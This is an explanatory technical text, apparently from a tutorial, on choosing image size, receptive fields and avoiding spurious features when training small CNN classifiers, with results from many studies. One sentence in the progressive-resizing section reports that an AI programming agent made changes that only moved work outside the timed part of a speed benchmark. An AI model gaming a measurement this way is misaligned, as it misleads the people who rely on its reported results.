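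Even a perfect lens cannot always capture that much detail, because turbulence in the air blurs the image. Nishikawa calculates that, under one assumption about turbulence, only about 62 points across such a bird are distinguishable at one kilometre. Enlarging the blurred picture to 224×224 adds no information.

The formula also shows why it helps to crop the picture to the object before shrinking it. Suppose a phone with f equal to 3,000 takes a photograph 4,000 pixels wide of a lemon that is 8 cm long and 2 metres away. The lemon is 120 pixels long in the photograph. If a program shrinks the whole photograph to a width of 32 pixels, the lemon is about one pixel long. If it first crops the photograph to a 150×150 square around the lemon and shrinks that to 32×32, the lemon is about 26 pixels long. The network does the same amount of computation in both cases.

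### Training time on small ImageNet pictures

Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *A Downsampled Variant of ImageNet as an Alternative to the CIFAR Datasets*, shrank every ImageNet image to 16×16, 32×32 and 64×64 pixels, keeping all 1,000 classes. At each size, they trained CNNs of various widths (wider networks have more filters per layer) and recorded the error and the training time on one Titan X GPU. That GPU is slow by today's standards, so the relative training times are more useful now than the number of days.

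The table compares runs that used roughly similar amounts of compute. Each cell gives the network's error rate, followed by the training time.

| Approximate budget | 16×16 | 32×32 | 64×64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 66.6% (1.0 days) | 68.0% (0.8 days) | – |
| 2 days | 59.9% (2.7 days) | 56.9% (1.5 days) | 62.4% (2.1 days) |
| 4 days | – | 45.4% (4.9 days) | 49.8% (3.4 days) |
| 6 days or more | – | 41.0% (13.8 days) | 39.6% (6.4 days) |

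With about two days of training, 32×32 gave the lowest error. The network for 16×16 images was wide, but the images contained little detail, while the one for 64×64 images, with 0.44 million weights, was too narrow to make good use of the extra pixels. With more time, 64×64 became the better choice. The narrow 64×64 network in the last row, with 6.2 million weights, reached a lower error than the wide 32×32 network, with 37.1 million, in less than half the time. The best image size therefore depends on the training time available, and it makes sense to vary size and width together. Depth also differed between the columns, from 20 layers at 16×16 to 36 at 64×64, so image size does not account for the whole difference in error.

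At 32×32, the widest network roughly matched AlexNet's 40.7% error on full-sized ImageNet images, which have about 50 times as many pixels. AlexNet was five years old by then, so the result reflects progress in network design as well as how much information a tiny image holds.

Accuracy varies widely between classes. Chrabaszcz and colleagues also found that, at 32×32, a network's five best guesses included the right class every time for trolleybuses but only 26% of the time for plastic bags. A project with a few classes of its own could therefore have accuracy far above or below the ImageNet average.

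The team also compared six methods of shrinking the pictures by training a small network on the shrunken pictures at six learning rates. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights. Five methods gave very similar errors. The sixth, which keeps the nearest pixel and discards the rest, gave the highest error at every learning rate. Skipping pixels can produce false patterns, which may explain this result.

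The best learning rates stayed in a similar range across all three image sizes and across networks that differed by up to a factor of 100 in the computation they needed. Someone who plans to train at 64×64 can therefore search for a good learning rate at 16×16 first.

### Starting small and enlarging the pictures

Progressive resizing means training the network on small pictures for the first few epochs, then on larger ones, and finally at the size it will use in practice. The early epochs take less computation, and the last ones let the network adjust to the finer detail. The network must accept several image sizes. The small network described earlier does not, because its linear layer takes 1,024 values and a 24×24 picture would leave only 576, but adding global average pooling would fix this.

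The technique has long been common in attempts to train ImageNet networks quickly, but it was adopted later for CIFAR-10, whose pictures are already small. The usual contest on CIFAR-10 is to reach 94% accuracy in the shortest time on one NVIDIA A100, a data-centre GPU. *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU* (Jordan, 2024) used a CNN with 1.97 million weights to nearly halve the earlier record of 6.3 seconds. The 94% target matches the accuracy of a person who sorted the pictures by hand. With wider networks and longer training, Jordan also reached 95% in 10.4 seconds and 96% in 46.3 seconds, so 32×32 pixels are enough for accuracy above the target.

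By 2026 the record was 1.98 seconds, still with full-sized pictures throughout. In July 2026 the AI model Claude Fable 5, working as a programming agent, cut it to 1.83 seconds with progressive resizing. Training began with 24×24 pictures, moved to 28×28 after a few epochs and ended at 32×32. A 24×24 picture has 56% of the pixels of a 32×32 one, and a 28×28 picture has 77%. Training time fell by only 7.6%, partly because the smaller pictures carry less information and the network needed slightly more training to reach 94%. The 1.83-second figure excludes other changes the agent made that only moved work outside the timed part of the run.

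### Training at one size and testing at another

Training on smaller pictures than the final ones sometimes improves accuracy as well as saving time. Touvron and colleagues traced this to the way programs usually prepare ImageNet pictures. During training, the program cuts a random region out of each photograph and resizes it to, say, 224×224, so that the network meets objects at many positions and scales. During testing, it shrinks the whole photograph and keeps the centre. Objects therefore tend to look larger in training than in testing. For a square photograph,

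(object size in testing) / (object size in training) = σ × K_test / K_train

K_train is the side of the training picture. K_test is the side of the whole shrunken photograph before the program crops it to its centre, and is typically about 15% larger than K_train. The random region covers a share σ² of the photograph. This share varies from 8% to 100%, so σ lies between 0.28 and 1. The ratio of an object's size in testing to its size in training averages about 0.8, so a lemon 100 pixels long in a typical training picture would be about 80 pixels long in testing.

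A CNN has no built-in way of recognising the same object at another scale and has to learn each scale from examples. Using larger test pictures makes the objects larger again. Touvron and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 at several sizes and tested each version at many sizes, with these accuracies:

| Tested at | Trained at 64 | Trained at 128 | Trained at 224 | Trained at 384 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
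| 64×64 | 63.2% | 48.3% | 29.4% | 12.6% |
| 128×128 | 68.2% | 73.3% | 65.4% | 48.0% |
| 224×224 | 55.3% | 75.7% | 77.0% | 70.5% |
| 288×288 | 42.4% | 73.8% | 78.4% | 75.2% |
| 384×384 | 23.8% | 69.6% | 77.7% | 78.2% |
| 448×448 | 13.0% | 65.8% | 76.6% | 78.8% |

In every column, the best test size is somewhat larger than the training size, and accuracy falls quickly at sizes further from the best one. On 224×224 test images, a version trained at 160×160 scored slightly higher (77.3%) than the version trained at 224×224 (77.0%), and it took 11% less time to train.

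Changing the image size also affects the averages the network computes from its last feature maps. These maps are 7×7 for a 224×224 image but only 2×2 for a 64×64 one, and an average over four positions varies more than an average over 49. At 64×64, almost 30% of the averages were exactly zero, compared with 0.5% at 224×224, so the final layer received values unlike those it had trained on. Touvron and colleagues corrected this by briefly retraining the last layers at the test size. A network trained at 224×224 and then adjusted this way for 384×384 reached 79.0% accuracy after 152 hours of training in total, while full training at 384×384 took 349 hours and reached 78.2%.

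The random enlargement in training causes most of the mismatch. Cutting out training regions of a fixed size instead reduced the benefit of larger test pictures from 1.4 points to 0.6 for the network trained at 224×224. A small project that trains without random enlargement should normally use the same image size for training and testing, and frame the objects the same way in both. If it trains with random enlargement, one or two larger test sizes are worth trying on the validation set.

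### Medical pictures and small details

Some classes differ only in small details. In a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, a doctor may need to see a cluster of tiny calcium deposits. Geras, Wolfson and colleagues (2017), in *High-Resolution Breast Cancer Screening with Multi-View Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained a CNN on mammograms of 2600×2000 pixels to predict the radiologist's assessment (incomplete, normal or benign finding). Their dataset contained 886,437 images.

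They measured the result with the area under the curve (AUC). For one class, the AUC is the chance that the network gives a higher score to a random case of that class than to a random case of another. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The average over the three classes rose with every increase in size:

| Picture size | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| 325×250 | 0.678 |
| 650×500 | 0.692 |
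| 1300×1000 | 0.722 |
| 2600×2000 | 0.733 |

The smallest images in this study had more pixels than the usual 224×224, but a deposit five pixels wide in the original would be less than one pixel wide in them. The comparison somewhat overstates the value of resolution, because the small images were too small to pass through all the layers, so the team skipped the later ones. Halving the training set at full resolution lowered the average AUC to 0.716, a slightly larger drop than halving the images' width and height caused. Training at full size took about four weeks, and the GPU's memory allowed batches of only four examinations.

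Most medical tasks in later comparisons lost less accuracy. *Rethinking model prototyping through the MedMNIST+ dataset collection* (Doerrich, Di Salvo and colleagues, 2024) tested ten networks on twelve sets of medical images at four sizes, with three seeds each. The table shows the results for ResNet-18, an 18-layer CNN.

| Pictures and measure | 28×28 | 64×64 | 128×128 | 224×224 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
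| All twelve sets, average accuracy | 79.7% | 83.4% | 85.7% | 86.2% |
| Blood cells, accuracy | 91.9% | 97.1% | 98.3% | 98.9% |
| Breast ultrasound, accuracy | 84.0% | 83.3% | 85.5% | 87.2% |
| Chest X-rays, accuracy | 94.8% | 94.8% | 94.8% | 94.8% |
| Chest X-rays, AUC | 0.738 | 0.756 | 0.782 | 0.790 |

On average, accuracy rose by 6 percentage points between 28×28 and 128×128 and by only half a point after that. For the CNNs VGG16 and DenseNet-121, the last increase in image size made almost no difference. The ranking of the networks also stayed largely the same across sizes, so Doerrich and colleagues recommend small images for early experiments.

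On blood cells, the gain from 98.3% to 98.9% removes more than a third of the remaining errors. The ultrasound test set has only 156 pictures, so each one counts for 0.6 percentage points, and the dip at 64×64 is a single picture on average. On chest X-rays, accuracy hides the effect of image size. The network has to report whether each of several findings is present, and most are absent from most X-rays, so answering "absent" every time is right about 95% of the time. Answering this way does not improve the AUC, which rises steadily with size.

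Doerrich and colleagues padded every image with black pixels to 224×224, so using smaller images did not shorten training. The padding suited their networks, which had been pretrained on ImageNet, but a network built for 28×28 images might give different results.

Other studies disagree about how much size matters. *The Effect of Intrinsic Dataset Properties on Generalization* (2024) trained a ResNet-18 on 1,750 pictures from each of several medical datasets, at sizes from 32×32 to 512×512, and found little loss at the small sizes. Each task had only two classes. In *Understanding the impact of image and input resolution on deep digital pathology* (2022), enlarging pictures of tissue from 96×96 to 448×448 raised accuracy from 79.6% to 86.0% when less than 1% of the training data was available. The originals were 96×96, so enlarging them added no detail. Accuracy probably rose because many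 standard networks shrink their feature maps 32-fold along each side, which leaves a 3×3 map from a 96×96 picture and a 14×14 map from a 448×448 one. Low accuracy on small pictures can therefore come from using a network designed for larger ones.

Full resolution may not be worth the extra training time, even when detail clearly matters. Krupiński, Wielgosz and colleagues (2023), in *Computer-Aided Cytology Diagnosis in Animals*, trained a ResNet-18 to tell whether a microscope picture of dog cells was in focus, which depends on fine detail. Accuracy was 97.1% on pictures reduced to about 224×224 and 98.5% on the 2592×1944 originals. Using the originals roughly halved the errors but raised the training time from 27 to 164 minutes, and the team kept the small pictures. Cutting out a random 1250×1250 region before shrinking raised accuracy to 97.9% with about 24 minutes of training, since each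 remaining cell then covered more pixels. That network worked best on regions of about the size it had trained on, and its accuracy fell sharply on smaller regions, which magnify the cells more.

### A procedure for choosing the size

The first step in choosing an image size is to set a performance target, because without one a slightly larger image will nearly always seem slightly better. For the fruit classifier, the target might be 95% accuracy with equal numbers of lemons, limes and bananas. If one class is rare, or one kind of mistake is especially harmful, the target should use a measure that reflects this, as the chest X-rays show. A minimum for each class may also be useful, since Nishikawa's ResNet50 had an accuracy of 89.8% at 112×112 but recognised only 85.9% of the white-tailed eagles.

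Three or four sizes, each double the last, cover a wide range with few training runs. For the fruits, these could be 16×16, 32×32, 64×64 and 128×128. The program should cut out the fruit before shrinking the picture, average pixels instead of skipping them, and prepare training and validation pictures in the same way. Each size needs its own network, trained from scratch, because testing a network trained at 128×128 on smaller pictures would underestimate the accuracy possible at those sizes.

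Each size also needs several seeds. Suppose five seeds per size give these average validation accuracies:

| Image size | Average validation accuracy |
|---|---|
| 16×16 | 89.0% |
| 32×32 | 95.4% |
| 64×64 | 97.0% |
| 128×128 | 97.2% |

The smallest size that meets the target is 32×32, but it does so by only 0.4 points. If single runs have a standard deviation of 1.2 points, the average of five has a standard error of 1.2 / √5 = 0.54 points, so the margin could be due to chance. Ten more seeds at 32×32 would reduce the standard error to 0.31 points. There is no reason to use 128×128, but 64×64 clears the target comfortably and is an alternative if its running time is acceptable.

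Closer comparisons need more seeds. When Nishikawa's two ways of handling small pictures differed by at least one point on average, a single seed usually ranked them correctly. For smaller differences, a single seed typically did so only 63% of the time, and ten seeds 89% of the time. Variation between runs also differs by task. It was 1.25 points for ResNet50 on the birds at 112×112, while Jordan gives 0.14 points as typical for CIFAR-10.

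If speed matters, the time to measure is the total from taking the picture to getting the answer, on the device that will run the classifier. Loading and resizing the picture may well take longer than running a network as small as the fruit classifier, in which case 64×64 images may take hardly any longer than 32×32 images.

The last step is to measure accuracy at the chosen size once on the test set and report it, even if it misses the target. Nishikawa chose 112×112 for ResNet50 because its validation accuracy of 90.5% met a target of 90%, and then reported the 89.8% it reached on the test set. Switching to another size after seeing this result would have made the test set a second validation set. More seeds would not have settled whether the true accuracy is above 90%, because all 30 networks were tested on the same 1,882 pictures. Allowing for the choice of test pictures, Nishikawa puts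 the accuracy between 88.7% and 90.8%, and only new test pictures could narrow that range.

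## Choosing a network that can take in the whole outline

A network may be unable to use an object's whole outline even when the image is large enough to show it. The edge filter described earlier detects a short piece of contour and responds the same way whether that piece belongs to a lemon, a banana or a plate. An object's overall shape depends on the relative positions of many such pieces, so some part of the network has to combine responses from opposite sides of the object.

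Some shape tasks don't require the whole outline. A banana can be told from a lemon by its concave inner curve, which is visible in a patch covering only part of the fruit. Telling long bananas from short ones requires a patch that includes both ends.

### Receptive field and image size

In the small network of 33,834 weights, each unit in the last feature maps has a receptive field 22 pixels wide. That is 69% of the width of a 32×32 picture but 10% of a 224×224 one. If an object fills the frame, the network can combine most of its outline in the small picture but only fragments of it in the large one.

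Two changes would widen the receptive field. The first is to add a fourth 3×3 convolution after the last pooling, where neighbouring units are 8 input pixels apart. This would widen the field by 2 × 8 = 16 pixels, but with 64 filters it would also add 36,928 weights, more than the whole network has now. The second is to dilate the third convolution, spacing each filter's nine weights two positions apart so that they span a 5×5 area. This would widen the field by 8 pixels without adding weights, but each filter would ignore the positions in between.

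| Network | Receptive field | Share of 32 pixels | Share of 64 pixels | Share of 224 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three convolutions | 22 | 69% | 34% | 10% |
| Third convolution dilated | 30 | 94% | 47% | 13% |
| Fourth convolution added | 38 | 119% | 59% | 17% |

Even with a 38-pixel field, the central units miss one row and one column of a 32×32 picture, because none of them is exactly in the middle. The work on effective receptive fields also showed that pixels near the edge of the field have little influence, so it is useful if the field extends somewhat beyond the picture.

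The receptive field can also be too wide. In *Size Matters*, Richter, Byttner and colleagues (2021) trained a ResNet18 designed for ImageNet on the 32×32 pictures of CIFAR-10. It has a receptive field of 413 pixels and reached 84.6% accuracy. A version with a smaller first filter and less early shrinking has a receptive field of 109 pixels and reached 92.0%. Enlarging the pictures to 224×224 for the original network gave 92.8%, although enlargement adds no detail. The receptive field may not be the whole cause, because the original network also shrinks a 32×32 picture to a single position before its last layer, while the modified one keeps a 4×4 map.

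Richter and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the output of each layer to find out which layers were useful. In VGG networks, which are plain stacks of convolution and pooling layers, accuracy stopped rising soon after the receptive field became larger than the picture. By that rule, a fourth convolution is worth trying on 32×32 pictures, but a fifth is unlikely to help because the units feeding it already have receptive fields wider than the picture.

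### What the last layer keeps

After the convolutions, the small network has 64 maps with 4×4 = 16 positions each. If f_k(p) is the value of map k at position p, a linear layer over all positions calculates the score of class c as

score_c = b_c + Σₖ Σₚ w_ckp × f_k(p)

Global average pooling followed by a linear layer calculates

score_c = b_c + Σₖ w_ck × (1/16) Σₚ f_k(p)

The first formula has a separate weight for every position, while the second has one weight per map, so moving values within a map doesn't change the second formula's result. A map with a single response of 8 has an average of 0.5 wherever that response lies. If one map detects hammer heads and another detects handles, the averages are the same whether the head is at the end of the handle or halfway along it.

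Averaging discards the most information about how an object's parts are arranged when the receptive field is small compared with the object. Less is lost with a wider field, because a single unit can then respond to a head on the end of a handle.

Keeping positions instead of averaging over them means the linear layer needs about 16 times as many weights. Moving a lemon 8 pixels to the right also moves its responses to positions with different weights, so the fruit must either always sit in the same place or appear in many places across the training pictures.

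### Classification from parts: the evidence from 2016 to 2022

A network can do well on ImageNet using only small patches of each picture. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built networks called BagNets by replacing many of the 3×3 filters in a ResNet-50 with 1×1 filters. Like the patch classifier described earlier, a BagNet averages its results over small patches and ignores their arrangement. With 17×17-pixel patches, each less than 1% of the picture, the network's five best guesses included the right class 80.5% of the time, about as often as AlexNet's. With 33×33 patches, the figure was 87.6%.

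This shows that parts are sufficient for most of ImageNet, but an ordinary CNN might still use more than parts. Brendel and Bethge therefore tested VGG-16, an ordinary CNN, on pictures that kept the local patterns of a photograph but scrambled their arrangement. Its top-five accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, though people found the scrambled pictures much harder to recognise. They also masked separate regions of a picture. When the regions were more than 30 pixels apart, the combined effect on VGG-16 was close to the sum of the separate effects, which suggests that the network combined distant parts very little. Deeper networks combined them more.

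Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, tested AlexNet and VGG-19, both trained on ImageNet photographs, with pictures that contained little besides shape. They counted a picture as recognised if the correct class was among the network's five best guesses out of 1,000. VGG-19 recognised 20 of 40 black silhouettes and AlexNet 15. When the team redrew the silhouettes as outlines with the same contours, VGG-19 recognised only three. On a separate set of 40 outline drawings, neither network's first choice was ever correct.

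The team then altered six silhouettes that VGG-19 had recognised, including a camel, a hammer and a violin. In one version they rearranged the parts, and in the other they kept the overall form but gave it a sawtooth edge. People saw each picture for one second.

| Silhouette | VGG-19, correct in top five | People, correct |
|---|---|---|
| Parts rearranged | 5 of 6 | 23% |
| Sawtooth edge | 0 of 6 | 92% |

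The contrast is striking, but it comes from only six objects. The sawtooth edge also adds hundreds of small contours that resemble something else, and VGG-19's guesses included poodles and other curly-haired dogs. Its failure may therefore be due as much to these misleading contours as to any inability to use the outline.

Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck (2016) had earlier reached a more favourable conclusion in *Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity*. They showed three CNNs drawings of 61 everyday objects in colour, in greyscale and as silhouettes, and accepted only the first guess. The networks named 80–90% correctly in colour, about 15 percentage points fewer in greyscale, and another 30 points fewer as silhouettes. Their score of around 40% on silhouettes was still far above chance, given the number of possible names. People also did considerably worse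 on silhouettes than on colour drawings, though they still did better than the networks.

The two sets of measurements hardly conflict. VGG-19's first guess was right for 12 of the 40 silhouettes (30%) used by Baker and colleagues, which showed different objects from those used by Kubilius and colleagues. The two groups disagree about how the networks got their correct answers. Kubilius and colleagues also used nine invented shapes that varied in their proportions and in whether they were spiky, smooth or block-like. The networks' later layers grouped the shapes by spikiness and smoothness, as people do, rather than by proportions. But spikiness is a property of short pieces of contour, so this result is also compatible with classification from parts.

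In 2022 Nicholas Baker and James Elder tested rearrangement more systematically. They cut silhouettes in half across the middle, mirrored the lower half and rejoined the halves, which keeps most of the local contour but disrupts the overall shape. They concluded that deep networks do not use the arrangement of parts as people do. Elder warned that this could be dangerous in practical applications, according to YFile, the news site of York University in Toronto, where he works.

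### Networks that had to learn arrangement

All of these tests used networks trained on photographs, which also contain texture and colour. (A later section covers the dispute over whether CNNs prefer texture to shape.) A network trained on pictures without texture might learn more about form. Farahat, Effenberger and Vinck (2023), in *A novel feature-scrambling approach reveals the capacity of convolutional neural networks*, trained CNNs with receptive fields of 11, 23, 47, 95 and 227 pixels on 224×224 pictures. One dataset contained hand-drawn sketches in 125 classes, and another contained colour photographs of animals in 50 classes.

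Accuracy rose with the receptive field on both datasets, but much more on sketches. Giving the 11-pixel network as many weights as the 227-pixel one closed only a little of the accuracy gap between them, so network capacity explains little of it.

The team then froze each trained network and trained a second one on top of it, whose receptive field covered the whole picture. One version of the second network received the features in their proper places, and another received them shuffled by a fixed rule. On sketches, adding the second network greatly improved results for the networks with small receptive fields, and shuffling removed much of the gain. On photographs, the gain was small and disappeared with shuffling. CNNs can therefore learn how parts are arranged, but they do so mainly when the parts alone are not enough. The same pattern appeared across ImageNet classes, where shuffling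 features at test time barely affected recognition of zebras and brain coral but strongly affected recognition of water towers and horse carts.

Even on sketches, widening the receptive field beyond 47 pixels, about a fifth of the picture's width, helped little. Farahat and colleagues conclude that the networks learned combinations of intermediate size and found no evidence that they captured the whole form. They suggest that a mid-sized combination, such as a horse's head, is more useful for classification because it is distinctive and still appears in most pictures of the class, while the full outline changes with every pose. So in a small project, a 22-pixel field on a 32×32 picture may be ample for many shape tasks, since it covers more than two thirds of the width, compared with a fifth in the sketches.

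### Visual anagrams

Mirroring half a silhouette is a weak test for symmetric shapes because it leaves them unchanged. Doshi, Konkle and colleagues avoided this problem in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025). They used an image generator to make sets of 16 square tiles that form, say, a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another. There were 72 such pairs of pictures, drawn from nine kinds of animal, and a network scored only if it recognised both pictures in a pair. Random guessing would get 1 in 81 pairs right, or 1.2%. A network that ignored the arrangement of the tiles would give the same answer to both pictures and score zero.

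The team tested 86 trained networks. These are some of the results:

| Network | Both pictures correct |
|---|---|
| BagNets (patches of 9 to 33 pixels) | 1.4–5.5% |
| ResNet-50 (CNN) | 16.7% |
| ViT-B/16, trained on class labels (transformer) | 23.6% |
| DINOv2-B/14, trained without labels (transformer) | 61.1% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16, trained on pictures with text (transformer) | 77.8% |

The low BagNet scores suggest that a network cannot solve the task from the seams between tiles. ResNet-50 scored higher, so it used some information about arrangement, but it recognised both pictures in only 12 of the 72 pairs. The best networks approached the human score.

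The two ViT-B/16 networks have the same basic design and similar ImageNet accuracy (76.4% and 75.0%), but their anagram scores differ by 54 points, so training mattered a great deal. Access to distant parts of the image also mattered. The score collapsed when Doshi and colleagues restricted each patch in a middle layer of DINOv2 to information from its close neighbours, but barely changed when they restricted each patch to information from distant ones.

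The older conclusion that deep networks do not use overall form no longer holds for large transformers trained in these ways, but it still describes the standard CNN fairly well. *When Models See Wholes* (Doshi, Fel and colleagues, May 2026) still describes current deep networks as often relying heavily on local texture. None of the anagram results comes from a small CNN trained on small pictures, whose receptive field covers a much larger share of the object.

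### Widening a finished network

Retraining a large network to use more of the outline takes a lot of computation, so Sawada, Iwata and Okuda (2026), in *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation*, tried a change that needs almost no training. They dilated the max pooling in a ResNeXt-50, a 50-layer CNN trained on ImageNet, so that each window skips every second position. They left all the filters unchanged and trained only a new final layer for each dataset. For comparison, they trained a new final layer on a network whose 3×3 convolutions had been dilated from the start of its ImageNet training.

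| Dataset | Original | Dilated pooling | Dilated convolutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silhouettes | 92.9% | 93.4% | 95.0% |
| Traffic signs | 84.7% | 86.4% | 85.8% |
| Sketches | 54.5% | 53.6% | 57.6% |
| Anime faces | 70.8% | 69.2% | 75.1% |
| Textures | 46.6% | 42.9% | 46.8% |
| Dog breeds | 71.5% | 58.7% | 45.0% |

Dilated pooling helped on only two of the first four datasets, although the paper's abstract reports consistent improvements on datasets dominated by shape. The gain on silhouettes was 7 pictures out of 1,400. A standard ResNeXt-50 has one max-pooling layer, near the input, and by the earlier formula, dilating it widens the receptive field by only 4 pixels. The large loss on dog breeds probably comes from disturbing fine detail that the later filters rely on. Dilated convolutions helped on all four shape datasets, but the network that used them had also been trained with them.

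In the first column, a CNN built for photographs sorted silhouettes into 70 classes with 92.9% accuracy after only its final layer was retrained. Its features therefore contained plenty of information about contours, even if they did not describe the whole shape. Some of the failures that Baker and colleagues found in older silhouette tests may have occurred because the final layer had never been trained on silhouettes.

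### Comparing two shapes

Some shape tasks are hard for a simple CNN even when every part of the picture is within reach. One is to decide whether two shapes in a picture are the same. Suppose each can be A or B, and each unit in the last maps covers only one of them. A linear layer then adds a contribution from the left shape, L, to one from the right shape, R:

same: L(A) + R(A) and L(B) + R(B)

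different: L(A) + R(B) and L(B) + R(A)

The two "same" scores add up to the same total as the two "different" scores, so the "same" scores cannot both be above a threshold while the "different" scores are both below it. The network needs either units that cover both shapes or another layer with ReLU before the final layer.

Even with extra layers, ordinary training often fails. Gupta, Rane and colleagues (2025), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation*, trained CNNs with 2, 4 and 6 convolution layers, each followed by three fully connected layers, on ten kinds of shape. For most kinds, accuracy averaged over ten seeds was close to the 50% expected from guessing. The exceptions included the 2-layer network, which reached 99% on one kind and 80% on another.

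The team then used the same pictures with meta-learning, in which the network takes a training step on a few labelled examples of one kind of shape and then tries new examples of that kind. The program adjusts the starting weights so that such a step works well for every kind. The 6-layer network became almost perfect on the kinds it had trained on. When the team withheld one kind from training and tested on it, accuracy was about 95% or higher for seven of the ten kinds and lower for arrows, lines and scrambled shapes. The usual way of training therefore limits the network more than its design does. For a small project, cropping the two shapes and comparing them directly is simpler.

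### Rotated objects

A CNN applies the same filters at every position but does not rotate them, so rotating an object changes which filters respond to it. If every banana in the training pictures lies flat, an upright banana produces responses in different feature maps and at different positions, and the final layer has not been trained to connect those responses with bananas. Averaging over positions does not solve this, because the responses are still in different maps.

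The usual remedy is to rotate the training pictures by random angles, unless the angle itself separates the classes, as with the digits 6 and 9. Rotating the validation pictures by 90, 180 and 270 degrees is a quick check, because these rotations rearrange pixels without blurring them. A large drop in accuracy means the training pictures cover too few angles.

### What to choose for a shape task

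For objects that a program can crop and centre, a sensible starting point is a 32×32 picture and the three-convolution network with its linear layer over positions. If the classes differ in overall proportions or in how distant parts are arranged, a fourth convolution is the first thing to add. If the task needs 64×64 pictures, the receptive field of even four convolutions covers only 59% of the width, so the network needs another pooling and convolution, which widen the field to 78 pixels. If the object's position varies, averaging over positions is reasonable as long as the receptive field covers most of the object.

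A standard ImageNet network with unmodified early layers is a poor choice for pictures this small. If arrangement is essential and computing time is not a constraint, a pretrained transformer such as DINOv2 with a new final layer is worth comparing, given its anagram score.

Comparing the small network with a restricted version can show whether the larger receptive field is useful. Replacing the second and third convolutions with 1×1 filters cuts the receptive field from 22 pixels to 10, and averaging over positions then removes most of the information about how the parts are arranged. The restricted network should have more filters per layer, so that the two networks have similar numbers of weights. If it classifies silhouettes as accurately as the full network over several seeds, small parts are enough to separate the classes, and a wider receptive field is unlikely to help.

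## Why training picks up features that have nothing to do with the class

A network that can take in the whole fruit may still learn to ignore it, because the loss depends only on the network's scores and the labels. Anything in the picture that helps raise the correct class's score lowers the loss. *Invisible Shortcuts* (2026) notes that networks therefore learn spurious features as long as these help reduce the training error.

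### Lemons on wood and limes on white

Suppose someone photographs 500 lemons and 500 limes, and 95% of the lemons happen to lie on a wooden table and 95% of the limes on a white one:

| | Wooden table | White table |
|---|---|---|
| Lemons | 475 | 25 |
| Limes | 25 | 475 |

A network that answers "lemon" for a wooden table and "lime" for a white one gets 950 of the 1,000 pictures right. Held-out pictures from the same shoot have the same mix of tables, so the network also scores about 95% on the validation and test sets, and the scores don't reveal the problem. If someone photographs new fruit and chooses each table by coin toss, the network scores 50%, which is no better than guessing.

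A network could reach 100% accuracy using only the colour of the fruit. But if the fruit is small in the frame, the table fills most of the picture and affects many more of the filter responses. Which feature the network relies on depends on how quickly each one reduces the loss, and on how much the network still has to learn once one of them is enough to classify most pictures correctly.

### How the pull on the weights fades

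With two classes, the cross-entropy loss depends only on the margin m, which is the score of the correct class minus the score of the wrong one:

loss = ln(1 + e^(−m))

A small increase in the margin lowers this loss at a rate of 1 / (1 + e^m). This rate is the example's weight in the next training step, and it shrinks as the network becomes more confident:

| Margin m | Weight of the example |
|---|---|
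| −4 | 0.982 |
| 0 | 0.5 |
| 2.94 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.018 |

For a rough calculation, reduce the network to two numbers: a, the table's contribution to the margin, and b, the fruit's contribution. The 950 ordinary pictures have margin b + a, and the 50 exceptions have margin b − a. Training starts with both numbers at zero, so every picture has a weight of 0.5. The pull on each number is the total weight of the pictures where its feature indicates the correct class, minus the total weight of those where it indicates the wrong one:

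table: 950 × 0.5 − 50 × 0.5 = 450

fruit: 1,000 × 0.5 = 500

If both features were equally strong, the fruit's contribution to the margin would grow slightly faster than the table's. If the table's filter responses are twice as strong, the gradient on its weight doubles, and each change in that weight has twice the effect on the margin. The table's contribution then grows four times as fast as before, at 1,800 compared with 500 for the fruit.

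In the extreme case, the table's contribution reaches its best value, ln(0.95 / 0.05) = 2.94, before the fruit's contribution has grown at all. Each ordinary picture then has a weight of 0.05, and each exception has a weight of 0.95. The pull on the fruit's contribution is 950 × 0.05 + 50 × 0.95 = 95, less than a fifth of its starting value, and half of it comes from the 50 exceptions.

Researchers call this effect gradient starvation. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) proves that it occurs in a simplified model of a neural network and demonstrates it in a network with 500 hidden units, trained on points in a plane. When a narrow horizontal gap between the two classes allowed a straight line to separate them, the network used only horizontal position. When a slight shift of the points closed the gap, it used both horizontal and vertical position. In the first case, neither longer training nor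 weight decay, which shrinks all the weights a little at every step, made the network use both.

### Memorising the exceptions

The two-number model eventually learns the fruit from the remaining pull, because nothing else can fit the exceptions. A real network can also fit them by memorising details unique to each photograph, such as a scratch on the peel or the edge of a shadow. With two classes, the small network described earlier has 25,634 weights, which is probably enough to respond to such details in 50 pictures.

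Suppose the network memorises enough details of the training pictures for every margin to reach 4. Training accuracy is then 100%, and the pull on the fruit's contribution is 1,000 × 0.018 = 18, less than 4% of what the pull was at the start. New pictures don't contain the memorised details, so the network's answer for them depends on the table.

*The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) compared two versions of an artificial task. In both, the real feature always matched the class, while a spurious feature five times as strong matched it in 90% of the training examples. When the examples contained only these two features, the model learned the spurious one first but later shifted to the real one, and it correctly classified new examples where the spurious feature did not match the class. When each example also contained its own random numbers, the model memorised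 the exceptions in the training data and failed on new ones.

The team also proved that a linear model trained on very many examples follows a spurious feature on new examples if the feature is strong enough and the training examples have enough individual detail. This holds even if the feature matched the class in only slightly more than half of the training examples.

Networks show signs of memorising photographs too. The Waterbirds dataset consists of waterbirds and landbirds pasted onto water or land backgrounds, with most birds on the background that matches their type. Bayat and colleagues estimated how much a network's confidence on a training picture would fall if they left that picture out of training. The estimated fall was larger for birds on the unexpected background. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) attributes the memorisation of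 such exceptions to a small share of a network's units.

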